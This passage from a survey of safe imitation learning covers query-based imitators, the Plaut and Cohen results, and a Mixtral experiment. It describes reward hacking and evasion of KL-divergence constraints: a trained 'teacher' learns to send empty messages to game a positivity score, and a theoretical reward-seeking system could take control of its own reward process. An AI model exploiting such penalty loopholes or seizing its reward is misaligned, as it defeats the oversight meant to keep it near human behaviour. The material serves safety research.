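L × the distance between the two situations.

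With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying the old answer adds at most 0.01 to the risk at that step. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, if any departure from the demonstrator's action were fatal, the imitator would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even when the demonstrator's policy is easy to learn.

The level crossing with the failed lights shows how strong the assumption can be. Photographs of the crossing with the lights working and with them out differ by only a few pixels. If driving on is safe in the first situation and fatal in the second, the distance between them must be at least 1/L, so either L is very large or the imitator must represent the two situations as very different.

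Plaut and colleagues reply that the method works with any representation of the situation and needs from it only the distance to the nearest stored example. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply that distance. But the guarantee still depends on the distances reflecting danger, and networks often fail to recognise unfamiliar images, as the evidence on EnsembleDAgger showed.

### The algorithm and its conditions

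The impossible case has a demonstrator whose policy gets more complicated as the run gets longer. The positive result therefore assumes that her policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, in one of two senses:

- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, and the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. "Not too concentrated" means that no small region is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.
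- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force by choosing each situation after seeing how the learner did on the last. In this case the situations can come in any order.

Suppose a driver brakes above some threshold speed and not below it. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep picking a speed in the middle of the range that could still contain the threshold.

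The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar situations. It replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximate it and gives them equal weight. Then, at each step:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the demonstrator and reduces the weight of every policy that predicted a different action.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
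3. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the demonstrator took *that same action*. If this is too far away, it asks her and stores her answer. If not, it carries out the proposed action.

Random queries limit how often the imitator is wrong, and the distance test limits how much risk each mistake can add. Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation and the run has a million steps. The algorithm asks at random in 10% of steps and treats a stored example as close if it is within 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, so the total extra risk is about 0.01 × L. The logarithms can multiply this figure by more than ten.

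When each situation is described by n numbers, the extra risk shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the query rate in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table shows how slow this is, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per situation | Extra risk after a million steps | Query rate after a million steps | Steps until the query rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² |
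| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ |

ALVINN steered using a 960-pixel camera image. If each pixel counted as a separate dimension, the query rate would reach 1% after 10⁷⁶⁸⁸⁴ steps. A builder would need a representation with very few dimensions in which local generalization still holds.

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods because exact posteriors are hard to compute, but their algorithm has a similar problem because it updates every policy on its list. With a VC dimension of 10, two numbers per situation and a million steps, the list could contain about 10⁶⁴ policies. They describe the running time as an open question.

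Like the Bayesian imitator, they also assume that the true demonstrator belongs to the class. Their advantages are that the class can be uncountable and needs no prior weights, and that the total extra risk goes to zero.

### When actions have lasting effects

Regret compares the imitator and the demonstrator in the same situations, so it doesn't count the harm of getting into a bad situation. If the imitator drives onto an icy bridge that the demonstrator nearly always avoids, regret is calculated as if she were on the bridge too, and the imitator looks no worse than she does.

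Plaut and colleagues ended the 2024 paper by asking whether an imitator could do well when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, answer that it can. Their learner also asks a demonstrator for help and transfers knowledge between similar situations. They prove that both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than the length of the run, even with infinitely many possible situations. They suggest that this may be the first proof that a system can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

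Regret here is lost reward, and its total may keep growing, whereas in the 2024 result the total extra risk vanishes. The weaker guarantee still limits the probability of catastrophes that end all future reward. Suppose the demonstrator earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and the learner's regret after a million steps is 1,000. A catastrophe in the first half of the run would lose at least 500,000 in reward, so its probability can't exceed 0.2%.

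### A reward-seeking system held close to an imitator

The 2025 learner aims for reward from the start. Language models trained for reward are usually also penalized for departing from an imitator, with the penalty measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the imitator is a Bayesian average.

Any model of the demonstrator can be modified so that it makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, and then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The modified model doesn't have to contain the plan, because a short program can search for one. It is k bits longer than the original, which covers the search program, descriptions of the reward and the event, and a number that the search uses.

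As with the two models at the level crossing, ordinary data can't distinguish the two versions, so the second keeps 1/2ᵏ of the original's weight until the event happens. Every model on the list has such a second version, and together these versions give the plan a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ once the event occurs. A system that follows the plan with certainty therefore diverges from the average by at most k bits, or about 0.69k nats, the unit developers use.

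The system incurs this penalty once, however long it then follows the plan. If k were 100, the penalty would be 69 nats. Even a limit of 0.0001 nats per action allows a total penalty of 100 nats over a million actions, which is more than enough to switch to the plan.

More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest new event last month, and point out that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

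The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a system that could get the highest reward by taking control of the process that rewards it, which the demonstrator would never do. This outcome would not occur if the system couldn't find such a plan or if the reward's maximum were harmless.

Using another measure of divergence would not solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. If a system's distance from the demonstrator herself were limited to 1%, it could still cause a catastrophe in almost 1% of runs, even if she never caused one.

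### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model close to the state of the art at the time. The reward-seeking system played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1. The system could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

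The teacher learned to send empty messages, which tended to get empty replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. It used most of its limit on the first few messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted empty messages, so continuing to send them used little more of the limit.

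A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the system stayed close to the imitator while moving further from the people whose text the imitator learned from. They are guessing about the training data, which they didn't measure.

Another language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the trained one 85% of the time when total divergence was limited to 10 nats, and 89% of the time when the limit was 20 nats. Empty messages were no less common in longer conversations, even though the same total limit allowed less divergence per word.

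The experiment supports the claim that a reward-seeking system can use a small divergence to switch permanently to a simple behaviour. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that plans for near-maximal reward are simple in general. The behaviour in the experiment was a rude silence, which is far less harmful than a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four runs at 10 nats because it hadn't learned to earn much reward, so the results describe only systems that had optimised successfully.

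### The remedy and its price

The remedy is to measure the system's divergence from the minimum-rule imitator instead of from the average. At the level crossing, driving on gives a divergence from the average of about 6.9 nats, well within a limit of 10. With the minimum rule, driving on exceeds any finite limit as long as the true model is in the top set. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

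A drawback is that caution also uses up the limit. At the fork with α = 0.04, the imitator's unaided probabilities were 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right. A system that always chose for itself would diverge from these by at least log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, however it chose between them. After eight such forks, it would have used almost all of a 10-nat limit and would have to ask the demonstrator. Developers can encourage the system to act when it can by giving no reward for unfinished runs, but someone may have to remain available indefinitely.

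Staying close to a human's behavior also limits how far a system can surpass human performance. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance but not the best possible.

The remedy is still untested. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a step towards a practical version, but they would want a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour before anyone relied on one where a catastrophe is possible.

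### The results side by side

The table leaves out constants and some logarithms. T is the length of an episode in the first two rows and of the whole run in the others.

| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judah and colleagues | Restarts, a simulator, a deterministic demonstrator among the candidates | Loses at most e per episode | T log(T³/e) in favourable cases, T⁴/e in the worst case |
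| Sekhari and colleagues | Restarts, a true model among N candidates per step, a margin of at least m on the demonstrator's path | Loses at most T² log N / m² over all episodes | D times as many as the limit on losses |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A demonstrator from a learnable class, local generalization | Total extra risk of catastrophe goes to zero, judged in the same situations | Rate goes to zero, very slowly in many dimensions |
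| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Knowledge transfers between similar situations, standard learnability conditions, no restarts | Average lost reward goes to zero despite irreversible actions | Rate goes to zero |
| Bayesian imitator | True demonstrator on the list with prior weight w above α, no restarts | With probability at least 1 − α/w, never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the demonstrator would | Expected sum of the cubed query probabilities is finite, but the proven limit is enormous |
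| Reward-seeking system near the minimum-rule imitator (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) | Same as for the Bayesian imitator | With probability at least 1 − α/w, stays within the chosen divergence of the demonstrator | Asks whenever no action fits the limit, with no separate bound on how often |
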